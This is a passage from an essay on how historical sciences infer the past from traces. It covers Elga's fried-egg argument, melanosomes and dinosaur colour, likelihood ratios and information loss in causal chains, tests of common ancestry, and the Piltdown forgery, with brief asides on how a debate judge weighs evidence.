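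At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan. By 8:05 there is a cooked egg in the pan, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has it on videotape. If we ran the laws of physics backwards from 8:05, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air would converge on the egg, which would uncook, come together and rise back into its shell. This would require perfect coordination among an enormous number of molecules.

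Elga then moves a few molecules in the pan very slightly and runs the laws backwards again. The displaced molecules bump into their neighbours, and the disturbance spreads until the converging waves can't form. The egg stays in the pan, where, further back in time, it cools and eventually rots.

Played forwards, this second history begins with a puddle of rotten slime in a pan. The slime gradually becomes fresher, warms up, and by 8:05 looks just like a recently fried egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's tape form in equally strange ways. Nothing in this history up to 8:05 violates the basic laws of motion, yet nobody cracked an egg. The traces and the laws together therefore don't guarantee that someone did. Elga says the same construction is possible for many everyday processes, including glass shattering and milk mixing into coffee.

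None of this is a reason to doubt that Gretta cracked the egg, but the reason to believe it can't be that the laws exclude every alternative. *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011) replies by defending Lewis's wider theory, counting the laws of the special sciences as well as the fundamental ones. It includes among them the second law of thermodynamics, which an egg that un-rots would violate on a large scale.

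Cleland can also fall back on her weaker, probabilistic version of the thesis. This version requires strange pasts, such as one in which nobody cracked the egg, to be extremely improbable. The laws of motion alone do not make them so, because by Elga's reasoning almost all the molecular arrangements very close to the real one at 8:05 have such a past. The usual remedy, defended by the philosopher David Albert, is to assume that the universe began in a highly ordered state.

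Turner's doubt is more practical. He regards the asymmetry as one of several general arguments, for optimism or pessimism, that philosophers have tried to make without empirical research, when only such research can show how much information a process preserves. The probabilistic version of the thesis may be true of most events soon after they happen and still not help with the shards under the refrigerator. To know whether a particular question can be answered, someone has to estimate the likelihood ratio for the surviving traces, which the thesis does not provide.

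### Bread prices and sea levels

Cleland's method also assumes that an unlikely coincidence among traces usually points to a common cause. Sober's best-known counterexample concerns sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain, which nobody thinks have a common cause. Sober and Barrett (1992) explain in *Conjunctive forks and temporally asymmetric inference* that both have risen over about the last two hundred years, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread.

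San Pedro 2010, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces the figures Sober used to illustrate the point:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.6 |

Sea levels are above average in half of the years, and so are bread prices. If the two were statistically independent, both would be above average in about a quarter of the years (1/2 × 1/2). Instead, both are above average in half of the years, the last four.

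Defenders of the principle have replied in several ways. One is to combine the cause of the sea levels and the cause of the bread prices into a composite event and call that the common cause. Sober and Barrett answer that this would erase the difference between common and separate causes. The economist Kevin Hoover says the pattern is only an association in the sample and does not reveal a real correlation between the two quantities. The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts the correlation but attributes it to mixing data from different periods. San Pedro cites a theorem that one can always add a common cause mathematically to a model that lacks one, though he grants that the added cause may have no physical meaning.

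Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to defuse Sober's example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and proposes a revised principle. Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices*, argues that even a weaker principle fails because of cases in evolutionary biology. Two species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because each evolved it separately, as birds and bats did with wings.

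The counterexample is a weaker objection to Cleland's principle than to Reichenbach's stricter one, because on Cleland's account scientists prefer a common cause only when nothing they know suggests otherwise. Sober rejects a common cause here because it is "simply not very plausible, given the rest of what we believe", so he and Cleland both rely on background knowledge to decide. Still, the example shows that a correlation between two steadily rising quantities is little evidence of a common cause, since any two such quantities will rise together. There is no such general reason for iridium and shattered quartz to appear in the same thin layer of clay.

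### The colours of the dinosaurs

In his 2005 case for pessimism, Turner used the colour of dinosaurs as one of his main examples of local underdetermination. Artists had painted dinosaurs in whatever colours seemed plausible, and nothing in the fossils appeared to favour any colour over another. Turner predicted that scientists would probably never find out what colour dinosaurs were.

At about the same time, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student at Yale, was looking at squid ink. According to Lius in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, a course on fossil preservation had led Vinther to investigate why the ink turns into a solid lump instead of disintegrating. He never found out, but under the microscope he saw dark balls, a few hundred nanometres across, that looked the same in fresh ink as in fossil ink hundreds of millions of years old. He suspected that they were melanosomes,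 the structures inside cells that hold the pigment melanin.

Feathers also contain melanosomes, whose shape varies with their colour in living birds. Those with mostly black pigment are long, and those with mostly reddish pigment are round. If these shapes survived in fossils, they might reveal an animal's colour even after its pigment had changed.

Vinther's supervisor, Derek Briggs, was sceptical. Paleontologists, including Briggs, had already seen such structures in fossils and identified them as bacteria. As a test, the two examined a feather about a hundred million years old that still had visible dark and light bands. If the structures were melanosomes, they should appear only in the dark bands, and that was where Vinther found them. He and his colleagues published the result in 2008.

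Two teams applied the method to dinosaurs in 2010, in papers published within a week of each other. One team, which included the paleontologist Mike Benton, found only the round kind of melanosome in filaments from the tail of *Sinosauropteryx*, a small predator, and inferred that the dark stripes on its tail had been chestnut to reddish-brown. Vinther's team sampled 29 feathers from different parts of *Anchiornis*, a small winged dinosaur, and compared them statistically with the feathers of living birds. They reconstructed a mostly grey animal with a reddish-brown crest and black-and-white wings.

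Scientists had known of fossil feathers since the discovery of *Archaeopteryx* in 1861, and from the 1990s they had many feathered dinosaurs from China. According to Turner, it never occurred to anyone before Vinther to look for melanosomes in the feathers. Some people had even seen the surviving traces, but nobody knew how to interpret them.

### What the shape of a melanosome shows

Some paleontologists still dispute the method. Mary Schweitzer argued that the structures Vinther identified as melanosomes could be bacteria, because the two look almost the same on a feather, and that he needed chemical tests to tell them apart. Vinther replied that bacteria should be all over the animal, but the structures appear only where pigment would have been, such as in the eyes and the dark parts of feathers. He also measured melanosomes from hundreds of animals and found them much smaller than the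 bacteria in Schweitzer's study.

Vinther has the stronger argument on this point. Both hypotheses predict small round objects, but only his explains why they would stop at the edge of a dark band.

A harder objection is that fossilization may change the shapes of melanosomes. When Maria McNamara put feathers under high temperature and pressure to imitate fossilization, the melanosomes survived but shrank. Vinther later did a similar experiment and found that some became unrecognizable. He answers that the laboratory may not reproduce how fossils form, and Benton thinks that real melanosomes mostly keep their shape. But the 2010 studies depended on comparing fossil shapes with modern ones, so a change in shape could lead researchers to infer the wrong colour with confidence.

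McNamara also doubts that shape is a good guide to colour. A 2019 study that Vinther worked on put the accuracy of his predictions at 62%, which McNamara contrasts with the 95% confidence that scientists usually require of their statistics. But the two percentages measure different things. The 95% standard limits how often chance alone would produce a seemingly significant result, while 62% is how often the method picks the right colour. How good 62% is depends on the number of colours to choose from, since random guessing would be right half the time with two colours and a fifth of the time with five.

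Vinther says that the method's accuracy also varies by colour. It identifies black and reddish-brown well, but grey is difficult to distinguish from some shades of blue. If so, a single accuracy figure for the whole method hides these differences. The same fossil might provide strong evidence about whether a feather was black or reddish-brown, but almost none about whether it was grey or blue.

Researchers have already used other traces to correct one early result. In 2012 a team used melanosomes to infer that *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers. A year later another team used X-rays to map the chemical remains of the pigment across a whole feather, rather than sampling particular points, and found that the feather was lighter in color, with black edges and tips.

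The method also has limits that better microscopes won't remove. Melanosomes provide no evidence about pigments other than melanin, which Schweitzer expects dinosaurs also had. The shapes of melanosomes in the skin of ancient reptiles may be too uniform to reveal colour, so the method may not work for dinosaurs without feathers. Schweitzer now thinks scientists can tell dinosaurs' colours "in part", but she is unsure how rigorous the answer can ever be.

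### Evidence from other past events

Turner had looked for traces of colour and concluded that they were gone. In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that both pessimists and optimists pay too much attention to traces. Past events also depended on one another, so what scientists know about one can be evidence about another.

One of Turner's examples is the snowball Earth hypothesis. Some 50 million years after the great freeze, the fossil record shows a burst of new kinds of animals, known as the Cambrian explosion. The ancestors of those animals must have lived through the freeze, which is a reason to think the ice cover was incomplete. Scientists have used climate simulations to compare a fully frozen planet with a "slushball", and Turner notes that one simulation left a belt of open water near the equator where life could have survived. The freeze may have contributed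 to the explosion by isolating small populations, which then evolved in different directions.

Currie's longer example is whether sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, were warm-blooded. They grew from about 5 kilograms to 10,000 times that weight in around twenty years, too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But warm-blooded animals need far more food. A 5-ton African elephant spends 16 hours a day eating, and the largest sauropods weighed 50 tons. If sauropods were warm-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts with very little effort.

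The anatomy of sauropods suggests how they ate enough. A long neck let them reach a lot of vegetation without moving their bodies. They swallowed it without chewing, so they did not need a mammal's specialized teeth or the large head that holds them, and a small head made the long neck possible. Researchers have also fermented living relatives of the plants sauropods ate to estimate how nourishing those plants were. The evidence about feeding and the claim about body temperature therefore support each other.

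This example combines several kinds of evidence. The growth rates come from the structure of fossil bones, which are traces, but the energy needs are inferred by analogy with living animals, and the food value comes from experiments on living plants. Turner agrees that analogy and modelling are common in the historical sciences. He mentions researchers who made living birds run through mud to learn how footprint spacing relates to speed, and others who built models of duck-billed dinosaurs' crests to study their sound.

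He is more doubtful about such evidence. In *Making Prehistory* he argued that analogy with living things is unreliable and has led scientists to make a number of mistakes about the past. In 2015 he cited a book of deliberately unusual dinosaur paintings, which includes a chubby *Parasaurolophus* that fits the fossils. The same book shows a cow as artists might draw it if they treated its skeleton like a dinosaur's, as a strange, streamlined animal.

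Simulations have a similar weakness. A model with open water at the equator shows that a slushball was possible, but not that it happened. When past events are linked, an error in one hypothesis can also carry over to the next. If the estimated growth rates of sauropods turned out to be wrong, the argument for warm blood would weaken, and so would the part of the feeding account that depends on it. Currie says that the evidence for warm-blooded sauropods is fragmentary and so far inconclusive.

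Even so, his point broadens what can count as evidence. We may still be able to answer a question about an event that left no surviving traces of its own, if the event affected something else that did. For example, early animals were more likely to survive if some of the sea stayed open, so their survival is some evidence that it did, even though it is not a mark the ice left in the rocks.

### Forecasting which questions will stay open

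Some philosophers took the discovery of dinosaur colour as support for optimism about historical science in general. They reasoned that if even this question could be answered, the fossil record probably holds many more clues than it seems to. Turner admits that he lost his bet "in dramatic fashion", but he rejects the inference. He thinks his own mistake was to draw a pessimistic conclusion about historical science from a few hard cases, and that an optimist who generalizes from one success makes the same mistake.

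He still thinks he classified the question correctly. Before 2008, theories of fossilization gave some reason to expect that the colours were lost, which is all the fourth condition requires, though those theories later changed. Each success also tends to raise more detailed questions. Nobody knows whether young *Sinosauropteryx* were the same colour as adults. Dinosaurs probably saw ultraviolet light, as birds do, so a reconstruction in colours that humans can see may miss much of what the animals displayed to one another.

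Immanuel Kant wrote that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass, and many readers think Darwin proved him wrong. Turner still thinks that giving up such forecasts altogether would be too cautious, since researchers and their funders have to decide which questions are worth pursuing. He also considers allowing only short-term forecasts, but points out that this rule would not have kept him from error, because even a short-term forecast in 2005 that dinosaur colours would stay unknown would have been wrong.

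Currie suggested to him a distinction that works better, between forecasting that existing methods will not answer a question and forecasting that no future method will either. The narrower forecast about dinosaur colour was correct, since nobody has worked out the colours with the methods of 2005, but the wider one was wrong. For the same reason, a debater who shows that no known test can settle a dispute has not shown that it can never be settled.

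Yet some of the broader predictions about what we will never know seem safe. Turner is confident that nobody will ever learn exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid struck, or whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago. Too few animals become fossils for the record to preserve the size of a population at one moment. Optimists can accept this. Turner says everyone agrees that scientists know a good deal about prehistoric life and, presumably, that much of it will remain unknown. Cleland also accepts that researchers may not find a smoking gun even when one exists.

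Neither side has a reliable rule for telling in advance which questions will eventually be settled. Turner adds that a pessimistic forecast can be self-fulfilling. If everyone agrees that no evidence will ever distinguish two hypotheses, nobody looks for any. If Vinther had known of Turner's prediction and believed it, he might have dropped the question and returned to his work on squid.

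## How weak traces add up, and when they do not

The shape of a melanosome is weak evidence about whether a feather was grey or blue, and many other traces are no better. Several weak traces can still make a strong case together, but its strength depends on whether they are independent. Traces are independent if, once we know whether the event happened, observing one doesn't help us predict another.

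### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose a historian suspects that a flood struck a village in 1420. She finds river silt under a barn, a scar in the rings of an old oak, a rebuilt bridge, an abandoned mill and a gap in the tax records. Each is three times as probable if there was a flood as if there was none, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the traces are independent, the ratios multiply:

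3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Suppose also that the odds of a flood in that year were 1 to 100 before she looked. One trace raises them to 3 to 100, a probability of under 3%. All five raise them to 243 to 100, a probability of about 71%.

The ratios multiply because the probabilities of independent traces multiply. If 60% of flooded villages have silt and 30% have scarred oaks, 18% have both. If 20% of villages without a flood have silt and 10% have scarred oaks, 2% have both. Each trace alone gives a ratio of 3 to 1, and the two together give 18 to 2, or 9 to 1.

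The traces have to be independent both in villages that flooded and in villages that did not. A war could have destroyed the bridge, emptied the mill and kept the tax collector away. Those three traces would tend to occur together even where no river had flooded, and as a group they might favour a flood by only 3 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. The ratio for all five would fall from 243 to 27, and the probability of a flood from 71% to 21%.

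### Many traces from one source

Now suppose the historian has no silt and no oak, only later books that mention the flood. Every one of their writers relied on a single chronicler, who was right about floods 90% of the time, whether or not one had happened. Let r be the combined likelihood ratio of the books for "the chronicler reported a flood" over "he reported none". Their ratio for the flood itself is then:

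(0.9r + 0.1) / (0.1r + 0.9)

If each book has a ratio of 3 for what the chronicler wrote, and the books are independent once that is given, the results are:

| Number of books | Ratio for the chronicler's report (r) | Ratio for the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 243 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | just under 9 |

No number of books based on the chronicle can raise the ratio above 9, because 9 is what the historian would get from reading the chronicle itself (0.9 / 0.1). With the same prior odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 9 gives a flood a probability of about 8%. A second chronicler, equally reliable and working independently, would raise the ratio to 81 and the probability to 45%.

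The ceiling depends mainly on how often the source reports things that did not happen. A chronicler who missed half of all floods, but reported one only 1% of the time when there was none, would have a ceiling of 50, much higher than the ceiling for the chronicler who was right 90% of the time.

The iridium deposited at the end of the Cretaceous was similarly limited as evidence. As long as geologists thought that eruptions could spread the metal around the world, finding it at more sites could do little to show whether it came from an asteroid or a volcano.

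A debate judge has the same reason to ask where statements come from. Ten quotations from one laboratory report cannot be better evidence of what happened there than the whole report.

### Information lost along a chain

The ceiling is an instance of a general theorem about chains of causes. Sober and Steel state it in terms of mutual information, which measures how much, on average, someone learns about one variable by observing another:

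I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values that X and Y can take. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent and positive otherwise.

Suppose a distant cause D affects a nearer cause P, which affects an observed effect E, and that D influences E only through P. The data processing inequality is then:

I(D;E) ≤ I(D;P) and I(D;E) ≤ I(P;E)

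In a chain of causes, the effect carries no more information about the distant cause than the nearer cause does, so later links can't restore what an earlier one lost. A copyist may happen to reverse a predecessor's mistake, but a reader who has only the last copy can't tell where that happened.

Repeated copying can quickly weaken a record as evidence. Suppose a record contains a single yes or no, and each copyist reverses it 10% of the time. After k copies, the chance that the record is still correct is (1 + 0.8ᵏ) / 2. This chance is 90% after one copy, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. It falls to 66% after five copies and 55% after ten, when the ratio is about 1.2.

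The other theorem, the Markov chain convergence theorem, concerns what happens over very long times. It applies to a system with a limited number of states that meets four conditions:

1. The probabilities of moving from one state to another never change.
2. Every state can eventually lead to every other.
3. The system doesn't cycle through its states in a fixed rhythm. (It is enough that it can always stay where it is for a step.)
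4. The current state screens off everything earlier, so that someone who knows it would predict the next state no better by also knowing the system's history.

In such a system, the mutual information between past and present shrinks exponentially toward zero as the time between them grows. The data processing inequality needs only the screening-off condition, but it shows that information cannot increase along a chain, not that it eventually disappears.

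Some processes don't meet these conditions. Sober and Steel consider a population in which every individual has trait A or trait B and mutation never occurs. Chance alone eventually leaves everyone with the same trait, and after that nothing changes. If everyone now has A, the evidence favours a past population with 100% A over one with 5% A by 20 to 1, however long ago that was.

Even where the convergence theorem applies, a limit at infinite time may not matter much to people studying life on Earth, which is only about 3.8 billion years old. The rate of loss matters more to them.

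### How branching preserves information

A single chain of copies can only lose information, but an ancestor may have many descendants. Sober and Steel describe a case in which a recent ancestor has two living descendants and a much older one has a hundred. The hundred together may carry more information about the older ancestor than the two carry about the recent one.

Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, worked out how much branching is enough to preserve information about a tree's root. In their model, a fair coin sets the root to one of two states. Each branch copies the state to the next level but reverses it with probability e, independently of the other branches. An observer sees only the last level, the leaves, and has to guess the state of the root.

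If every point splits into d branches, the leaves keep some information about the root, however many levels down they are, when:

d(1 − 2e)² > 1

If b(1 − 2ε)² is below 1, where b is the number of branches and ε is the copying error, the observer's chance of guessing correctly approaches 50% as levels are added. With two branches and a 10% error, this quantity is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, and the signal survives. With a 20% error, it is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, and the signal dies out. The critical error for two branches is about 14.6%. With three branches, the signal survives a 20% error, since 3 × 0.6² = 1.08.

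The square comes from an upper limit on the information that the leaves carry about the root. A leaf n levels down carries at most (1 − 2e)²ⁿ bits, where one bit is the complete answer. Evans and colleagues prove that all the leaves together carry at most the sum of their separate amounts. There are dⁿ leaves, so the total is at most [d(1 − 2e)²]ⁿ bits. With two branches (d = 2) and a 20% error rate (e = 0.2), twenty levels produce more than a million leaves, which together carry at most 0.0014 bits.

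They used a weighted majority vote among the leaves to show that the signal survives above the threshold, and were surprised that such a simple method had the same threshold as the best possible one. The two methods can still give different answers for a particular set of leaves. In one of their examples, most of the leaves favour one state, but that state would have required four copying errors and the other only three, so the minority state is more likely to be right.

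Surviving information can still be weak. If the root has two branches, each with a 10% chance of error, all the information the leaves carry about the root has passed through the two points just below it. Someone who saw those two points directly would guess the root's state correctly 90% of the time, so adding more leaves cannot raise the accuracy above 90%.

The rule that information at most adds up does not hold for all evidence. Suppose two cards have the same colour if a coin landed heads and different colours if it landed tails, and each card is equally likely to be red or black. Seeing one card reveals nothing about the coin, but seeing both reveals how it landed. Such evidence is awkward for debate because a judge who examined only one piece would learn nothing, and Irving and colleagues worried about judgments that require someone to combine several lines of evidence.

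The threshold is exact for two states with equal error rates, but not in general. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) states that recovery is always possible above the threshold and sometimes possible below it. According to *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020), the threshold is never exact in the symmetric model with five or more states. But *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) notes that it is exact for any number of states if the observer sees the leaves only through heavy additional noise.

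Sober and Steel (2002), in *Testing the Hypothesis of Common Ancestry*, applied the result to evolution. For a two-state trait that changes at the same average rate in every lineage, they derive the limit

I(X;Y) ≤ n e^(−4rt)

where X is the ancestor's state, Y the states of its living descendants, n the number of species, t the time since the ancestor lived and r the rate of change. (The e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) Their example has 1,000 species, an ancestor 20 million years old and one change per 2 million years, which makes rt equal to 10. The species then carry less than a hundred-trillionth of a bit about the ancestor, so no method can do noticeably better than a guess. Each additional expected change per lineage would need about 55 times as many species to make up for it.

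### Evolutionary trees from five proteins

In 1982, David Penny, L. R. Foulds and Michael Hendy tested whether independent traces of evolution agree. If a group of species shares one history, different proteins should lead to similar family trees. For each of five proteins, they compared 11 mammals and looked for minimal trees, which explain the differences between species with the fewest changes.

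Eleven species can be joined in 34,459,425 different trees, if the trees don't specify a root. Three species can be joined in only one way. A fourth can attach to any of three branches, a fifth to any of five, and so on up to the eleventh, which can attach to any of 17, so the total is 3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17. Computers at the time could not check them all, so the team devised a method for discarding whole batches of trees that could not beat the best one found so far.

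In *Families of Trees and Consensus*, Hendy, Steel and colleagues (1988) recalled 31 minimal trees for the five proteins and described those from different proteins as "very similar". They measured similarity by counting the groupings that appear in only one of the two trees being compared, which for 11 species gives a distance from 0 to 16. Only about one random pair in 25,000 has a distance of 6, which means that the trees share five of their eight internal branches. Rodrigo (2009), a biologist who later developed a related test, reports that the distances between the protein trees were highly unlikely to have arisen by chance.

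The trees did not agree perfectly. When Hendy and colleagues compared trees from six proteins, those from the same protein mostly clustered together. They concluded that each protein deviates from the true tree in its own way. One might separate rabbits from rodents, for instance, while others place them together. Combining the proteins tends to cancel errors that differ in this way, but not an error common to all of them.

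Sober and Steel object in their 2002 paper that agreement can arise without shared ancestry. They imagine four unrelated lineages, S, T, U and V, in conditions that make S and T almost certain to end up with one version of every trait, and U and V with the other. Every set of traits will then produce a tree that groups S with T. Neither chance nor common descent explains this agreement well. Traits that follow different rules can also produce conflicting trees even when the species are related. Sober and Steel therefore think agreement among trees is a poor test of common ancestry without some assurance that both kinds of error are rare.

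They also prove, more generally, that a hypothesis of separate origins can fit any data as well as common ancestry does if it can assume enough different rules of change for different traits. The best-fitting versions of the two hypotheses then have a likelihood ratio of 1. To address this, they use the Akaike information criterion, which scores a hypothesis by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each adjustable quantity.

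Rodrigo doubts that the test could have counted against evolution. If the five trees had been no more alike than random ones, biologists would have looked for an evolutionary reason, such as genes passing between species. The biochemist Douglas Theobald had a different objection. He told Scientific American that the researchers "aren't testing universal ancestry". Eleven mammals may share a history even if life as a whole has several origins.

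In *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, White, Zhong and Penny (2013) tested common ancestry another way. They divided species into two natural groups, such as the two main groups of flowering plants, and estimated the proteins of each group's ancestor separately. If the groups share an origin, the two ancestors should resemble each other more than their living descendants do. The ancestors were more alike in the flowering plants, where the test used 51 proteins. If the groups had no common ancestor, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. As a control, they compared proteins in one group with different proteins in the other and found no such effect.

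Combining eight comparisons gave a probability of about 10⁻¹³². The method assumes that the tests are independent, but some of the comparisons reuse the same species. For example, one compares two groups of birds, and another combines those groups and compares them with a third. The combined figure may therefore exaggerate the strength of the evidence, but the case hardly depends on it, since one of the eight comparisons alone gave about 10⁻⁴⁴.

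### Why useless similarities matter more

The objection about unrelated lineages raises the question of which similarities are good evidence of common ancestry. Charles Darwin called useful, or adaptive, similarities "almost valueless" to biologists who classify species by descent. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins help any animal that swims, so the two might easily have evolved them separately. A shared feature that is useless or harmful is much better evidence, because two species are unlikely to have evolved it separately. For the same reason, shared spelling mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct spellings.

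Sober and Steel show that a similar principle holds for the past of a single population. They again assume that mutation never occurs and that enough time has passed for everyone to end up with the same trait. The likelihood ratio for i individuals with trait A in the past, rather than a smaller number j, is

i / j

if neither trait has an advantage, and

(1 − cⁱ) / (1 − cʲ)

if natural selection consistently favours one of them. The constant c is below 1 when selection favours A and above 1 when it favours B.

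Suppose everyone now has trait A, and compare how probable that outcome is if 50 individuals had A in the past with how probable it is if only 10 did. If neither trait has an advantage, the outcome is 5 times as probable with 50 carriers. If selection favoured A (c = 0.9), it is only about 1.5 times as probable, because A would probably have taken over from either starting point. If selection opposed A (c = 1.1), it is about 73 times as probable. A harmful trait that began with only ten carriers would almost certainly have disappeared, so its success is strong evidence that it was already common.

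Usefulness doesn't always weaken the evidence, however. Selection sometimes favours whichever trait is more common. An initially rare trait then struggles to spread, so finding it everywhere says more about the past than it would if chance alone had been at work. When selection favours the rarer trait, the opposite is true. (Both results assume that the smaller past number was under half the population.)

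The best-known argument of this kind for the common ancestry of all life comes from Francis Crick, who called the genetic code a "frozen accident". In this code, the letters UUU stand for the amino acid phenylalanine. They could apparently have stood for another amino acid, such as isoleucine, just as well, yet nearly all organisms use the same code. Separate origins would probably have produced different codes.

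In their 2002 paper, Sober and Steel accept, with reservations, the argument that the shared genetic code is evidence of common ancestry. They say the argument requires only that an organism which already has a code can hardly survive a change to another. It therefore doesn't need all codes to be equally good. This answers researchers who have argued that the existing code is the best possible one, which might seem to make it a useful similarity like fins. But nobody had calculated how difficult a change of code would be, and Sober and Steel were reluctant to rest so large a conclusion on one trait. They point out that all the amino acids in proteins are also left-handed, although right-handed ones would evidently work too, and that the two facts together support common ancestry better than either does alone.

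### Whether varied evidence is always better

In *Historical Reconstruction*, Forber and Griffith (2011) argue that strong support for a claim about the past consists in agreement among several independent lines of evidence. They use the impact hypothesis as their main example and find strong support for parts of it, but they stress that the conditions for such support are strict.

The convergence account differs in emphasis from Cleland's account of the search for a smoking gun. Currie treats the two as competing descriptions of how historical science works and thinks neither is complete. They are compatible when expressed in likelihood ratios. A smoking gun is a trace with a large ratio between the hypotheses still in contention, while convergence combines several smaller ratios into a large one.

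In Currie's sauropod example, the claims that the animals were warm-blooded and that they fed heavily support each other. Bone structure that shows fast growth makes warm blood more probable, which in turn makes heavy feeding more probable. It would be a mistake to then cite heavy feeding as additional evidence of warm blood, because that would count the same bones twice. The feeding claim adds support only if there is separate evidence for it, such as the food value of the plants.

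Many philosophers have held that, all else being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than repeated evidence of one kind. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this can fail when the reliability of the sources is unknown. In their model, an instrument is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and reports at random.

Suppose that an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and that an unreliable one reports "yes" 20% of the time, whatever the truth. Two "yes" reports have a likelihood ratio of about 5.1 if they come from different instruments and 7.25 if they come from the same one. The second report from the same instrument is stronger evidence because an unreliable instrument would rarely report "yes" twice, so the agreement is evidence that the instrument works. If the chance of being reliable rises to 50%, two instruments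 give the stronger evidence, with a ratio of 36 against 26 for one.

This is consistent with the limit on the chronicler's books, because Bovens and Hartmann's instrument takes a new measurement each time, whereas every book repeats the chronicler's single record of the flood.

Their result also depends on an unreliable instrument giving random answers. Suppose instead that a broken instrument gets stuck and repeats its first answer forever. With the original figures, one "yes" then has a ratio of 2.25, and a hundred more from the same instrument do not change it. A witness with a fixed bias is more like the stuck instrument than the random one, and a judge gains nothing by asking that witness the same question again.

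## What changes when interested parties select or forge the evidence

People who supply evidence often stand to gain from the judge's decision, and they can mislead the judge in two ways. They can forge evidence, or they can show only the true evidence that helps their side, which is called selective disclosure. A stuck instrument can also produce false evidence, and erosion can remove true evidence, but neither happens because of what the evidence would prove.

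### A forged human ancestor

In December 1912, Charles Dawson and Arthur Smith Woodward announced that they had found the remains of an early human ancestor in a gravel pit near Piltdown, a village in Sussex. Dawson was a solicitor and amateur archaeologist, and Woodward ran the geology department at what is now London's Natural History Museum. The remains included parts of a skull like a modern human's and part of a jaw like an ape's. The same gravel contained crude stone tools and the teeth of extinct elephants, which suggested that the remains were very old. A canine tooth turned up in 1913, followed by a slab of elephant bone shaped like a cricket bat. In 1915 Dawson reported a molar and more skull fragments from a second site about two miles away.

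In *Further Contributions to the Solution of the Piltdown Problem*, Weiner, Le Gros Clark and colleagues (1955) concluded that someone had planted all the Piltdown finds. The jaw came from a young orang-utan. The forger had filed its molars flat, stained the bones brown to match the gravel, and added real fossils from elsewhere.

They also set out the strong case that had led so many experts to believe in the ancestor. The jaw had lain within a yard of a piece of the skull, each lacked its counterpart, and the two were much the same colour. The molars had worn flat, as human molars do and ape molars normally don't. Many people also expected to find an ancestor of about this kind in deposits of that age.

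Some anatomists objected from the start that the skull was human and the jaw was an ape's. They were right, but they assumed that both were real fossils, so they had to say that the two had ended up side by side by chance. Dawson's second site also had human skull and an ape-like tooth, so the same coincidence would have had to happen twice, and this won over some of the doubters.

Their opponents were right that the finds had a common cause, but that cause was a forger. Hardly anyone had listed forgery as a rival hypothesis, so every argument against coincidence counted in favour of the ancestor. The possibility of a forger also limits what any number of finds can prove, much as the single chronicler limited what the books about the flood could prove. If there was one chance in a hundred that a forger was at work who could supply whatever an ancestor would have left behind, the finds could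 never favour a real ancestor by more than 100 to 1.

The canine was particularly persuasive. Smith Woodward had made a model of the skull with a plaster canine in the gap, and in August 1913 the anatomist Arthur Keith publicly ridiculed the reconstruction. Less than three weeks later a real canine appeared in the gravel, and one specialist described it as "absolutely as modelled at the British Museum". Such a detailed match would normally be impressive, but whoever made the tooth could have studied the model first. De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues (2016), in *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created ‘Piltdown man’*, think the tooth was probably a direct response to the criticism. Geologists who predict a crater don't have to consider whether someone made it to match their prediction.

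### The tests that exposed the forgery

Buried bones absorb fluorine from groundwater, so older bones tend to contain more of it. In 1949 Kenneth Oakley, of the museum, used this to show that the skull and jaw were much younger than Smith Woodward had thought. But his method was imprecise for very small samples, and it couldn't distinguish a moderately old bone from a modern one. Both the skull and the jaw contained little fluorine, which seemed to support the view that they belonged together.

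The breakthrough came when Joseph Weiner, an anatomist at Oxford, suggested that the jaw was modern and that someone had faked it. He filed down and stained a chimpanzee's teeth and got something very like the Piltdown molars. Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark (1953), in *The Solution of the Piltdown Problem*, then re-examined the finds with forgery in mind. They repeated the fluorine test with better technique, and also measured nitrogen, which bone loses as its protein decays:

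| Sample | Fluorine (%) | Nitrogen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient bone from southern England | at least 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Piltdown skull | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Piltdown jaw | under 0.03 | 3.9 |
| Modern comparison (ape tooth for fluorine, fresh bone for nitrogen) | under 0.06 | 4.1 |

The jaw was as fresh as a modern one, and its staining didn't match the skull's. Iron had stained the skull fragments all the way through, but most of the iron in the jaw was at the surface. The jaw also contained chromate. Dawson had admitted dipping the first skull fragments in a chromate solution, supposedly to harden them, but those found after Smith Woodward joined the dig contained none. The jaw was dug up in Smith Woodward's presence, so it shouldn't have contained any either.

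The teeth provided further evidence. Chewing wears away dentine, the softer tissue inside a tooth, faster than the enamel around it, and leaves a hollow. On the inner cusps of the Piltdown molars, the dentine was level with the enamel. The 1955 report found nothing similar in 137 ape jaws and 200 human jaws. Under a microscope, the teeth showed fine scratches, as if from an abrasive.

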